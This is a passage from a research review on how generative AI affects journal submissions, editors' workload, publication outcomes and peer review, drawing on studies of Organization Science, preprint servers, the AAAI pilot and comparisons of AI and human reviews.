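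| 0.30 to 0.70 | 717 | 407 (56.8%) | 310 | 222 | 40 (5.6%) | 48 |
| Above 0.70 | 473 | 329 (69.6%) | 144 | 83 | 15 (3.2%) | 46 |

Gartenberg and colleagues write that papers scoring above 0.30 had desk rejection rates nearly 30 percentage points higher than the rest. But their own counts show a gap of 19 points, 61.8% against 42.7%.

The 3.2% in the bottom row will also rise, because 46 of the 144 papers sent to reviewers had no decision yet. If those 46 do as well as the 98 with a decision, editors will have invited about 4.7% of the heavily AI-written papers to revise, still well below the 12.7% for papers in the lowest band. Most of that gap arises before any reviewer sees the paper. Among papers with a decision after review, editors invited 15% of the heavily AI-written ones to revise and 23% of those in the lowest band.

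Papers with a little AI text did slightly better than those with almost none, though chance could easily explain the difference.

Other fields show a similar pattern. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, examined 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten cancer journals from 2021 to 2024. Editors desk-rejected papers with AI text substantially more often than other papers, wherever the authors worked. According to a passage quoted on Slashdot, editors desk-rejected flagged papers twice as often as the others in 2025. *MELD* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, reports that acceptance hardly varied across the lowest 90% of abstract scores and dropped in the highest 10%.

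### How much the prose mattered

AI-written abstracts at *Organization Science* were much harder to read, as measured by Flesch Reading Ease. The formula is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

The average abstract in January 2026 scored 1.28 standard deviations lower on readability than the average abstract in January 2021. Long words like "operationalization" lower the score sharply, since an extra tenth of a syllable per word has the same effect as eight extra words in every sentence. The AI abstracts were better by other measures, with fewer passive sentences, less hedging and more specific details such as numbers.

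Weaker writers turning to AI can't explain all of the drop. The online appendix to *More Versus Better* compares papers by the same author, and fully AI-written abstracts still score about one standard deviation lower than human-written ones.

But editors paid little attention to readability. A paper one standard deviation harder to read was only two or three percentage points more likely to get a desk rejection. The heavily AI-written papers were 1.3 standard deviations harder to read than those in the lowest band, which accounts for three or four points of the 26-point gap in desk rejections. Editors must have been objecting mostly to something else, perhaps the content or faults of prose that a syllable count can't detect, like the vague sentences and invented terms that wasted Hullman's time.

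### Whether AI text gets a paper rejected

Using a model might make a paper worse, or people with weak papers might be more likely to use one. Gartenberg and colleagues think both may happen. Some authors turn to AI as a last resort, hoping polish will make up for work they haven't done, and others accept the model's output without much scrutiny.

Comparing papers by the same author helps separate these explanations because it controls for whatever stays constant about the author. The appendix makes this comparison for 2,447 papers by first authors who had submitted at least twice. Across different authors, a paper with an AI score of 1 was 25 points more likely to be desk-rejected than one with a score of 0. Among papers by the same author, the gap shrank to 5.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

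The main text mentions this result only briefly, and a footnote discusses it. *In defense of more and better AI* (Thiel, 2026) argues that it could have been the headline result. Thiel reads it as showing that the AI effect on rejection is due entirely to who uses AI heavily. She also objects to the 0.30 threshold, which the editors chose themselves, because an author can supply the whole argument even when a model writes the prose.

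Who uses AI probably matters a good deal more than the AI text itself, but a modest penalty for the text is still possible. The standard error is 5.8 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 6-point advantage for AI text to a 17-point penalty. An abstract's score is also only a rough measure of how much AI text the paper contains, and such measurement error tends to shrink estimates, particularly when each author contributes only a few papers. If authors save AI for their own weaker papers, that would bias the estimate toward a larger penalty.

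Gartenberg and colleagues reply that the consequences for the journal are similar either way, since it still gets too many AI submissions. That is fair as far as the editor's workload goes, but the cause of the weak papers matters to an author deciding whether to ask a model for help, and to a journal considering a ban. If weak papers come from the same people whether or not they use AI, a ban might reduce how many they send, but it wouldn't make the papers any better.

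An experiment can show more than these records because researchers can hold the content constant. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) took 45 published computer science papers and had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each from text extracted from the paper. They paid 297 people with computer science backgrounds to edit three abstracts each. Some edited the original human abstracts and others edited GPT-4o's, and half of each group were told which kind they had. Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing where the edited abstract came from. An abstract counted as accepted if at least two reviewers rated it better than the published version.

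| | Started from an AI abstract | Started from a human abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Editors of the abstract not told its source | 70.6% accepted | 73.0% accepted |
| Editors of the abstract told its source | 77.3% accepted | 73.6% accepted |

None of these differences is statistically significant. When the research was the same and a person had edited the text, whether AI wrote the first draft made no detectable difference to reviewers. Editors who didn't know the source also made smaller changes to the AI abstracts, by about 63 characters on average, so the result wasn't simply due to people fixing bad drafts.

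This agrees with the comparison of papers by the same author, but the test is narrow because GPT-4o only had to summarize findings that had already passed peer review. An author who asks a model for a whole paper also relies on it for the theory and discussion sections, where it has far more chances to write something empty or wrong.

Editors might also have recognized the AI prose and rejected papers because they disliked it. Gartenberg and colleagues think this unlikely over most of the period, though they didn't test it. *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform where models review papers, provides some indirect evidence. The models gave AI-generated submissions lower scores than human-written ones, both among papers that human experts accepted and those they rejected. Dislike of AI prose is a less obvious explanation for scores from models than for scores from people, which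 suggests that many of those AI-generated submissions really were weaker.

### Authors outside English-speaking countries

Gartenberg and colleagues also tested whether AI helps researchers who write English as a second language. They identified teams whose members all worked at institutions outside the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. This measure is crude, since many people at those institutions write excellent English.

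Editors were 32 percentage points more likely to desk-reject these teams' papers, even after allowing for readability and AI score. Going from no AI text to all AI text raised the chance of desk rejection by about 19 points, equally for teams inside and outside English-speaking countries. Among papers that reached reviewers, the AI penalty applied to teams with at least one member at an institution in an English-speaking country but was close to zero for other teams.

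A biased detector can't explain the result, because Pangram gave the two groups practically identical scores before ChatGPT. Their scores diverged only afterwards, as one would expect if authors who find English harder use AI more. Evanko and Di Natale likewise found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI.

Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI is not leveling the playing field. The large gap that remains supports this, but their comparison can't show that AI failed to help the people who used it. Suppose AI raises a badly written paper's chance of getting past the editor's desk from 30% to 40%, and teams with good English already have a 40% chance without it. Comparing the two groups would show no benefit from AI, even though it had raised the chances of every team that used it by 10 percentage points.

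It is also unclear whether English was the main obstacle. Gartenberg and colleagues mention the choice of topic, theoretical framing and methods as other possible reasons for the 32 points. Thiel suspects that editors expect arguments to be organized in an Anglo-American way. A researcher trained in the German philosophical tradition may build an argument differently, and translating it into fluent English leaves its structure unchanged. If Thiel is right, an AI copyeditor won't help such researchers much, though an AI that reorganized the argument might.

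### Schools that reward publication counts

Many business schools promote people for publishing in a fixed list of journals, and some pay bonuses for it. One influential list, from the University of Texas at Dallas, contains 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Schools don't announce how strongly they reward such papers, so Gartenberg and colleagues inferred it from how much each school's output in the listed journals rose after the rankings began in 2005. They matched 48 schools whose output then rose sharply with 48 that had published about as much before 2005 but showed no such rise.

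After ChatGPT's release, each responsive school sent the journal about 0.10 more papers a month than its match, or a little over one extra paper a year. Nearly all of the increase came from papers with at least some AI text, which fits the idea that people who need publications use AI to produce more of them.

About 60% of the extra papers, though, scored between 0.15 and 0.30, the range that did best with editors. Only 14% scored above 0.70, the range that did worst, and that part of the increase is statistically weak and disappears when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded. Gartenberg and colleagues say that incentives drive "heavy reliance on AI writing in manuscripts", but their data mainly show that incentives are associated with light and moderate use. They caution that their measure of incentives is noisy.

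### More papers from each author

Submissions to *Organization Science* are only part of what researchers write. Preprint servers, where researchers post papers without waiting for review, give a broader measure of their output. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. (De Vaan, whose finding about polished prose appears earlier, is a co-author.) They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written by people, identified how its word choices differed from the originals, and flagged later abstracts that showed the same choices. They counted an author as an AI user from the first flagged paper onwards. They compared each user's monthly output before and after that paper with the output of similar authors who were never flagged.

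| Server | Main fields | All AI users | Authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia | Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | +36.2% | +37.7% | +23.7% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | +52.9% | +89.3% | +40.0% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | +59.8% | +88.9% | +46.2% |

The gains were largest for the people who probably found English hardest, so AI seems to help them finish papers, even if editors at *Organization Science* don't judge the papers more favorably.

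The exact percentages call for some caution because the method can date an author's first use of AI only when the author posts a paper, and an author in a productive spell posts more papers that it might flag. Some of the measured gain could come from people who were about to write more anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Their data also end in June 2024, before models could draft whole manuscripts as cheaply as Kustov estimates, so the effect may well be larger now.

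### When difficult prose is a good sign

Kusumegi and colleagues also used Flesch Reading Ease, but they reversed the scale to measure writing complexity. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted preprints, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. The signaling model in an earlier section predicts this reversal when polished prose becomes easy to produce.

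One study finds that a low Flesch score is a good sign in human papers, while the other treats it as a sign of poor writing. The *Organization Science* editors slightly favoured easier prose, so the disagreement may partly reflect the difference between management research and the sciences.

The reversal makes sense if long words appear for different reasons in human and AI text. A biologist writes "phosphorylation" because the paper is about phosphorylation, and a technical paper with a lot to report will be full of such words. A model adds long words whether or not the subject needs them, so on this view difficult prose is a sign of substance in human papers but not in AI text.

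The "decline in writing quality" at *Organization Science* is therefore better described as a decline in readability. Thiel makes a similar objection, and Gartenberg and colleagues say that in nearly all the reviews of their article, reviewers questioned whether it measured writing quality. Gartenberg and colleagues answer that every traditional measure got worse. But Miletić and Falk's experiment showed that a text with a worse Flesch score isn't always harder for experts to follow.

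### What gets into print

If editors reject the weakest AI-written papers, published papers should show much less damage than submissions. At *Organization Science*, nearly all published abstracts still score below 0.15.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines 69,209 published papers in health informatics, the study of data and computing in medicine. Papers with signs of AI assistance were cited about as often as the others over equal periods after publication. The papers with these signs appeared in journals with higher average impact factors, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited. They also cited more sources, on a wider range of topics, and more of their first authors worked outside English-speaking countries.

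Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that AI assistance isn't simply a sign of weaker scholarship. That is right for published papers, but editors had already accepted every paper in their sample. If editors hold all papers to the same standard, the AI-assisted papers they accept will resemble the others, however many weak ones they reject. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports no significant difference in reviewers' ratings between AI-assisted and human papers, but only among accepted papers, few of which were AI-assisted.

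The broadest study avoids some of this problem because about half of its papers are preprints. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences, looking for trends that changed direction after 2022. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged, including "underscore" and "establish", and 199 declined, including "good" and "happen". "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply.

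Bekkerman and colleagues found few other changes. Vocabulary within papers stayed about as varied as before, and the density of scientific terms kept rising as it had for years. Computer science papers were becoming more alike, but that had started long before ChatGPT. Papers in the health and life sciences also seemed to become more alike after 2022, but this trend disappeared when the researchers removed the standard statements about licensing and authors' roles that journals had begun to require. They conclude that scientific writing shows little sign of broad deterioration.

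These studies mostly measured the form of papers, however, which models reproduce very well. A paper without substance can still have nine conventional sections, fifty references and a normal density of technical terms. The results count against the fear that AI has already made scientific writing as a whole more uniform. They provide much less evidence on whether more papers are now weak, which is what worries editors.

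On arXiv, words typical of AI-generated text became about 130% more common between 2015 and 2025 in both abstracts and main texts. Researchers who judge AI use from abstracts alone, as Gartenberg and Kusumegi did, are therefore unlikely to be far wrong about overall trends.

Gartenberg and colleagues searched for papers that *Organization Science* had rejected and found 1.9% of the heavily AI-written ones (those scoring above 0.70) in other journals, compared with 0.8% of those scoring below 0.15. None of the heavily AI-written papers had reached a selective journal. The researchers conclude that such papers can be published in peer-reviewed outlets, which is true but rests on about 8 papers out of 412. The search turned up very few papers in any score band, even though some had been rejected as early as 2021. It probably missed many that had been published under a new title, and unrevised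 papers would have been easier to find.

### What the extra papers cost editors

*Organization Science* has coped by increasing its deputy editors, who make the first decision on each paper, from six to eleven, and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. All are volunteers. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, or about one every working day.

Munger guesses that a full first decision takes an editor about 20 times as long as a desk rejection. Of 100 papers scoring below 0.30, editors desk-reject about 43 and send 57 to reviewers. If a desk rejection takes one unit of work, that is 43 + 57 × 20 = 1,183 units. If submissions rise by 42% and all the extra papers score above 0.30, editors desk-reject 26 of the 42 and send out 16, which adds 346 units. They do 29% more work and invite about 14 papers to revise instead of 12.

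A heavily AI-written paper takes less of an editor's time than a human-written one, about 7 units compared with 12, because editors so often reject it without sending it to review. But among papers that received a decision after review, editors invited revisions for only one in every 6.5 heavily AI-written papers, compared with one in every 4.4 in the lowest band of AI use.

If *Organization Science* had desk-rejected every paper with an AI score above 0.70, it would have spared reviewers 144 of the 2,475 papers they were sent, or 6%. It would also have lost 15 of the 485 papers that editors invited to revise, or 3%, and perhaps a few of the 46 still awaiting a decision. A cutoff of 0.30 would have spared reviewers 18% of their papers and lost 11% of those invited to revise. Both rules have a limited effect on reviewers' workload because editors already reject most high-scoring papers, and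 most papers that reach reviewers have little AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues oppose automatic rejection, partly because authors would learn to get around it. They would use scores only to choose papers for a closer look.

Editors also lose some goodwill toward colleagues who submit AI-written articles. Anna Wexler of the University of Pennsylvania, who edits a journal, told Marketplace that seeing such submissions was "a little bit depressing and disheartening" (*AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself*, 2026). Even preprint servers, which don't need reviewers, have had to limit submissions. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that arXiv, the largest of them, recently capped how many papers each person can submit. Cutts (2026) gives the limit as two a month in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing,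 actually*.

When editors run out of reviewers, authors who had nothing to do with the surge in submissions also lose out. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, Turner (2026) describes submitting a paper to a journal that rejected it without review. The editors had no complaint about the paper, but said that submissions had risen dramatically over the past few months and that they didn't have the capacity to consider it.

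## How AI reviews compare with human reviews

The editors who rejected Turner's paper for lack of reviewers could have had a model review it within minutes, but whether that would have helped depends on how good the review was. Earlier studies mostly checked whether a model's score or verdict matched the human one. That is a weak test, because human committees often disagree with each other and two reviews can recommend rejection for entirely different reasons. Several newer studies look at the criticisms in the reviews instead.

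### Rating criticisms one at a time

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison. The researchers chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, whose original manuscripts and first-round human reviews were public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the manuscripts. The models ran as agents, so they could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so the models couldn't look up the human reviews.

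Kim and colleagues then split every review into review items, each a single criticism of one aspect of the paper. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 items on papers in their own fields. They first decided whether each item was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper and 1 covered things like typos. If the item scored at least 1, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. An item was "fully positive" if it was correct, scored 2 and had enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

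| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct items (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models made more mistakes than the top-rated human reviewer. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong, compared with one in thirteen of the human's. But the models' correct criticisms were more often significant, and for GPT-5.2 this more than made up for the errors. GPT-5.2 had a larger share of fully positive items than the top-rated human. The difference is statistically significant, but its confidence interval is wide, from 3 to 20 percentage points. The other two models were roughly level with the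 top-rated human.

The AI advantage depends on the ratings of significance, which the scientists agreed about least. Two scientists rating the same item agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60%. Random disagreement would make a real difference harder to detect without favoring either side. A bias they shared could favor one side, however, and they could usually tell which reviews were AI-written. The AI items had a fixed layout, with a headline claim followed by quotations from the paper and comments on them, while the human items were ordinary paragraphs. The layout may have made the AI criticisms seem more significant, or a dislike of AI may have lowered their ratings.

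Blocking websites also couldn't remove anything the models had learned about these papers in training. Every paper was eventually published, so the study can't show how well AI or human reviewers recognize a paper that a journal should reject.

### Five criticisms against nine

Human reviews in the study averaged 8.8 items, and one had 72. The AI reviews averaged 4.2, because Kim and colleagues told the models to raise at most five issues, starting with the most important, and to leave out minor ones. The researchers call this limit "a stricter bar for AI", but it seems more likely to have helped the models.

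A reviewer who notices four major problems and five minor ones could report all nine, making 44% of the items major, or only the five most important, making 80% major. The reviewer is equally perceptive in both cases. Human reviewers often list typos and unclear labels because authors want to fix them, and each of these lowers the share of fully positive items.

The totals look quite different from the averages. The scientists gave the top-rated humans 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 only 259, or about 5.0 and 2.4 per review. An author would therefore get about twice as many useful criticisms from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2, though mixed in with more minor ones. Consistent with this, the scientists thought GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the best human review 49% of the time, so they preferred the human one slightly more often than not. The other two models matched or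 beat it a little over 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the worst human review 73% of the time.

Kim and colleagues raised the limit from 5 items to 15 for a later model, GPT-5.4. It then produced 7.4 items per paper instead of 3.6, and the share that were fully positive rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. This suggests that the limit itself made little difference, and that any advantage comes from leaving out minor points. But an AI judge rated these items, and it was probably too generous. GPT-5.2 scored 89% on the same benchmark, whereas the scientists had given it 60%.

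A fairer test would have asked the human reviewers for their five most important criticisms, or compared only the first few items that each side considered major. Until someone runs such a test, the 60% and 48% figures are better evidence that GPT-5.2 can write a short list of mostly worthwhile criticisms than that it reviews papers better than the best human.

### What the models get wrong

Kim and colleagues also sorted 260 of the scientists' written comments into 16 kinds of weakness. Five of these kinds accounted for about three quarters of the comments.

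| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignoring what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Harsh or unreasonable demands | 46 |
| Calling something missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
| Repeating what the other AI reviewers said | 28 |
| Vague or wordy criticism with no clear request | 24 |

The most common kind is a true criticism that a specialist wouldn't make. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to release them. The criticism is of little use to the paper's authors or the editor because the authors can't change CERN's policy, though one could argue that the custom is bad for science and an outsider is right to object to it.

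The third kind is a plain error. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models. The paper had an equation for that correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues blame how the agents handle long documents. When the material exceeds what a model can hold at once, the model summarizes the earlier parts and loses details.

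The models were best at work that people find tedious. Of 132 comments praising them, 45 were about statistics and methods and 28 were about reading the submitted code. Reviewing a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions the authors had used. The scientist rating it was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

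These counts don't show how often each problem occurs, because the scientists' comments were optional and the questionnaire included a question about whether an AI reviewer had noticed anything the others missed.

### The AAAI pilot

Kim and colleagues reviewed papers that already had a decision. The AI reviews at AAAI, mentioned earlier, were of papers still awaiting one. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), the organizers describe how they produced all 22,977 reviews. The reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under $1 per paper, or less than $23,000 in total. OpenAI donated the computing.

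The system used GPT-5 but didn't simply ask it for a review. It worked in stages:

1. Software converted each PDF into plain text with the equations and tables marked up, because the model often misread them in the original.
2. The model examined the paper five times, looking in turn at its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check experiments and mathematics, and search the web for related work when judging significance.
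3. It combined its findings into a draft review.
4. It reread the draft against the paper, looking for unsupported claims and mistakes, and then wrote the final version.
5. A second model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and the organizers checked the ones it flagged.

To test whether the stages helped, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 published papers. A single prompt caught 43% of them, and the full system caught 64%. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about significance (45%), such as how the work compares with earlier research. Nobody tested human reviewers on the same errors, so we don't know whether the system catches more than people would. A sample of 100 reviews contained no invented references, a common worry about AI text. Only one of the sample's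 1,356 citations was faulty, and it named a real paper but the wrong venue.

The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they didn't replace any human reviewers. Authors and members of the reviewing committee could fill in a questionnaire about any review, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The organizers received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated AI reviews higher on six of the nine criteria and human reviews higher on the other three.

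| Criterion | Difference in average rating (AI minus human) |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors in the paper | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |
| Technical errors in the review itself | AI worse by 0.22 |
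| Overemphasis on minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |

This agrees quite well with the *Nature* scientists' finding that AI reviewers catch more problems but also make more mistakes. Different instructions probably explain why the AAAI reviews drew complaints about minor issues while the scientists rated AI reviews highly for significance. Kim and colleagues told their models to leave out minor points, but the AAAI system had to list weaknesses in detail.

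The survey has several problems as evidence of the AI reviews' quality. AAAI labeled the AI reviews, so people's opinions of AI could influence their ratings, and 58% of respondents said they had expected the reviews to be useful. Participation was also voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires, although nearly 23,000 papers received AI reviews.

The averages also combine responses from authors and committee members. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members about reviews in general, that alone would make the AI reviews look better. It can't be the whole explanation, because when Biswas and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, authors also preferred the AI reviews, and more strongly than committee members did. But authors had a reason to resent the human reviews, which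 came with scores that could get their papers rejected, while the AI reviews only offered advice.

Committee members, who had less at stake, were less impressed. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. The AI reviews may rarely have affected decisions, but Biswas and colleagues don't give a matching figure for human reviews, and reviewers can resist changing their minds after reading those too. A review can also help authors improve a paper without changing anyone's opinion of it.

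### Two smaller comparisons

The medical publisher BMJ has begun a comparison that will cover 200 submissions. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions* (Alahdab, Franco and colleagues) gives preliminary results for only five. Five models each reviewed every paper, which gave 25 AI reviews to compare with 10 human ones. One experienced editor scored them all on an established scale from 1 to 5. The AI reviews scored higher for identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.1 against 2.7), commenting on the writing and figures (3.7 against 1.8) and being constructive (4.0 against 3.0).

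Those are large gaps, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were older than the ones in the *Nature* study. But two or three weak human reviewers, or one editor's taste, could account for much of the difference. Alahdab and colleagues plan to have a second editor rate the reviews and to ask the authors what they thought.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, August 2026) reports results less favorable to AI. The researchers had GPT-5 and two open models, Llama 4 and Qwen3, review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. All three models were too generous. On the ICLR papers, human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, compared with 6.8 from GPT-5 and 7.9 from each of the other two. Llama 4 and Qwen3 gave accepted and rejected papers practically the same scores, so their scores were useless for deciding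 which papers to accept.

GPT-5's scores were more informative than that average suggests. They correlated at 0.62 with the average human score. If human reviewers' scores correlate at 0.5 with each other, as at NeurIPS in 2014, one reviewer's scores would correlate at about 0.63 with the average score of four or slightly fewer colleagues. GPT-5 therefore ranked papers about as well as a typical human reviewer would, though with only 50 papers, the true correlation could be from about 0.4 to 0.8. An editor could correct its inflated scores by subtracting 2.5 points.

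Fichtl and colleagues also counted how many of the human reviewers' criticisms each review included. At ICLR, GPT-5 raised 52% of them, while a single human reviewer raised 27% of the other reviewers' criticisms. But GPT-5's reviews were about 3,400 words long, compared with 450 for the human reviews. When the researchers compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 did about as well as a human. Its apparent advantage came from making more criticisms, and someone has to check the extra ones. GPT-5 raised 46% of the essential human criticisms but only 12% of the minor ones.

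AI probably wrote some of the reviews counted as human in this comparison. Pangram classed 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, so some of GPT-5's agreement with human reviewers may be agreement with reviews written by other models. The reviews in the *Nature* study are a better human baseline because many of those papers came out before ChatGPT or soon after it.

The study also shows why models shouldn't be the only judges of AI reviews. When GPT-5 rated the ICLR reviews out of 7, it gave its own reviews an average of 6.7 and the human reviews 3.5. It also gave Qwen's reviews 5.8, although Qwen couldn't distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. AI judges seem to give high ratings to fluent, detailed reviews whether or not the reviewer has assessed the paper well.

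### Newer models

All of these studies used models that companies have since replaced. Kim and colleagues ran some newer ones on a benchmark built from their data, which measures how many of the human reviewers' fully positive criticisms a model also raises. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 raised 27%, compared with 32% for GPT-5.2. Neither upgrade brought the model much closer to human reviewers on this measure. The newer models' reviews may still be better, because the benchmark doesn't count real problems that the humans missed.

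*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, November 2026) found that still newer models base more of their criticisms on the appendix, where authors put supporting details and extra experiments. The researchers gave 800 recent conference papers to two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), with a short prompt like one a busy reviewer might type. About half or more of the weaknesses these models listed drew on the appendix, compared with under 30% for GPT-5 and 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024.

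The difference is partly due to the choice of papers. The models reviewed papers with at least 15 pages of appendix, while the human reviews were of papers with at least 10. A criticism also counted if only part of its evidence came from the appendix, and just 14% of the models' criticisms of ICLR 2027 papers were about the appendix alone. But the models also hardly ever criticized the opening pages, where authors explain why the problem matters, while human reviewers often do.

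Ghosh and colleagues regard this as a bias, and for minor details it probably is. But an appendix can also contain the proof of the main theorem or an experiment that undermines the headline result. Many human reviewers don't read appendices, and ICML doesn't require them to. Ghosh and colleagues didn't check whether the criticisms were correct or important, so their results show that newer models read more of the paper, not that they review it worse. No study yet seems to have had experts rate these models' criticisms individually.

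The same pattern is appearing in reviews submitted by people. At ICLR 2027, 27.6% of the weaknesses in these reviews drew on the appendix, up from 11.3% a year earlier. If 8.4% of reviewers' own criticisms still draw on the appendix and 62% of models' criticisms do (the models' average on ICLR 2027 papers), about 36% of the criticisms in those reviews would have to come from models. This estimate is rough because appendix lengths differ, but it suggests that researchers will struggle to find a purely human baseline for future studies.

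### Whether AI reviews should accompany human ones

Most of these researchers conclude that AI reviews should supplement human reviews, not replace them. Kim and colleagues call current AI reviewers "complements to, not substitutes for" human ones. Fichtl and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own opinion before asking a model what they missed, so that the model doesn't influence it. In *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey dozens of systems, from models fine-tuned on thousands of reviews to teams of agents that divide up the work. They note on the first page that their survey isn't meant to support replacing human reviewers.

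AI and human reviewers notice different things, but so do different human reviewers. In the AAAI survey, 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have had trouble catching, and 49% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. In the *Nature* study, about a quarter of the AI items matched nothing in the human reviews, and scientists judged 82% of those correct. One human reviewer raised only 26% of another's criticisms, and one AI reviewer raised 27%. These differences are a good reason to have several reviewers, but they don't show that all of them must be human.

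The models' errors don't settle the question either. GPT-5.2 made more errors than each paper's best human reviewer but, if anything, fewer than the worst, and it did better than the worst on every other measure. Editors can't identify the worst reviewer in advance or count on getting three of the best.

Kim and colleagues tested replacement more directly by simulating three-reviewer panels for 53 of the papers. They counted the fully positive criticisms that only one panel member raised.

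| Panel | Items per paper | Fully positive | Fully positive and raised by one reviewer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| Two humans and one AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| One human and two AIs | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

Replacing one of the three human reviewers with AI did not change the last column, and it gave authors about four fewer items to read. Kim and colleagues recommend this panel to conferences that want to keep the quality of their current feedback while reducing reviewers' workload. This would substitute AI for one reviewer in three, so their advice goes further than their slogan.

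Replacing all three human reviewers with models looks much worse, partly because the models tend to repeat each other, but the measure exaggerates the loss. If two reviewers find the same fatal flaw, neither gets credit for it, although an editor would want to know about that flaw more than any other. Each model was also limited to five items, so three models could produce at most 15. Counting each shared criticism once and lifting the limit would probably narrow the gap, though nobody has shown that doing so would close it.

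These simulations measure how useful feedback is to authors, but there is much less data on how well AI reviews help editors decide what to publish. The scientists in the *Nature* study rated the significance of each criticism, not of the paper itself. At AAAI, the most common complaint in the written feedback was that AI reviews judged novelty and importance badly, and the system was also weakest on significance in the test with planted errors. These weaknesses, together with the models' lack of information about what is normal in a field, are the best reason in the data for keeping human reviewers on the panel.

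Nobody seems to have tested replacing a human reviewer with a model on real decisions. AAAI added AI reviews without removing any human ones. ICML randomly assigned some of its reviewers to one of two policies on AI use. Dudík reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or acceptance, but that reviews were 5.5% to 7.7% longer and rated slightly better under the policy that allowed limited help. Even that policy forbade reviewers to ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a model did the reviewing. A conference could test this by sending some papers to three people and others to two people and a model, then comparing the decisions and the errors found after publication. The existing evidence makes it reasonable to try panels of two people and a model, but it supports removing the last human reviewer much less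 strongly.

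## What happens when a few models review everything

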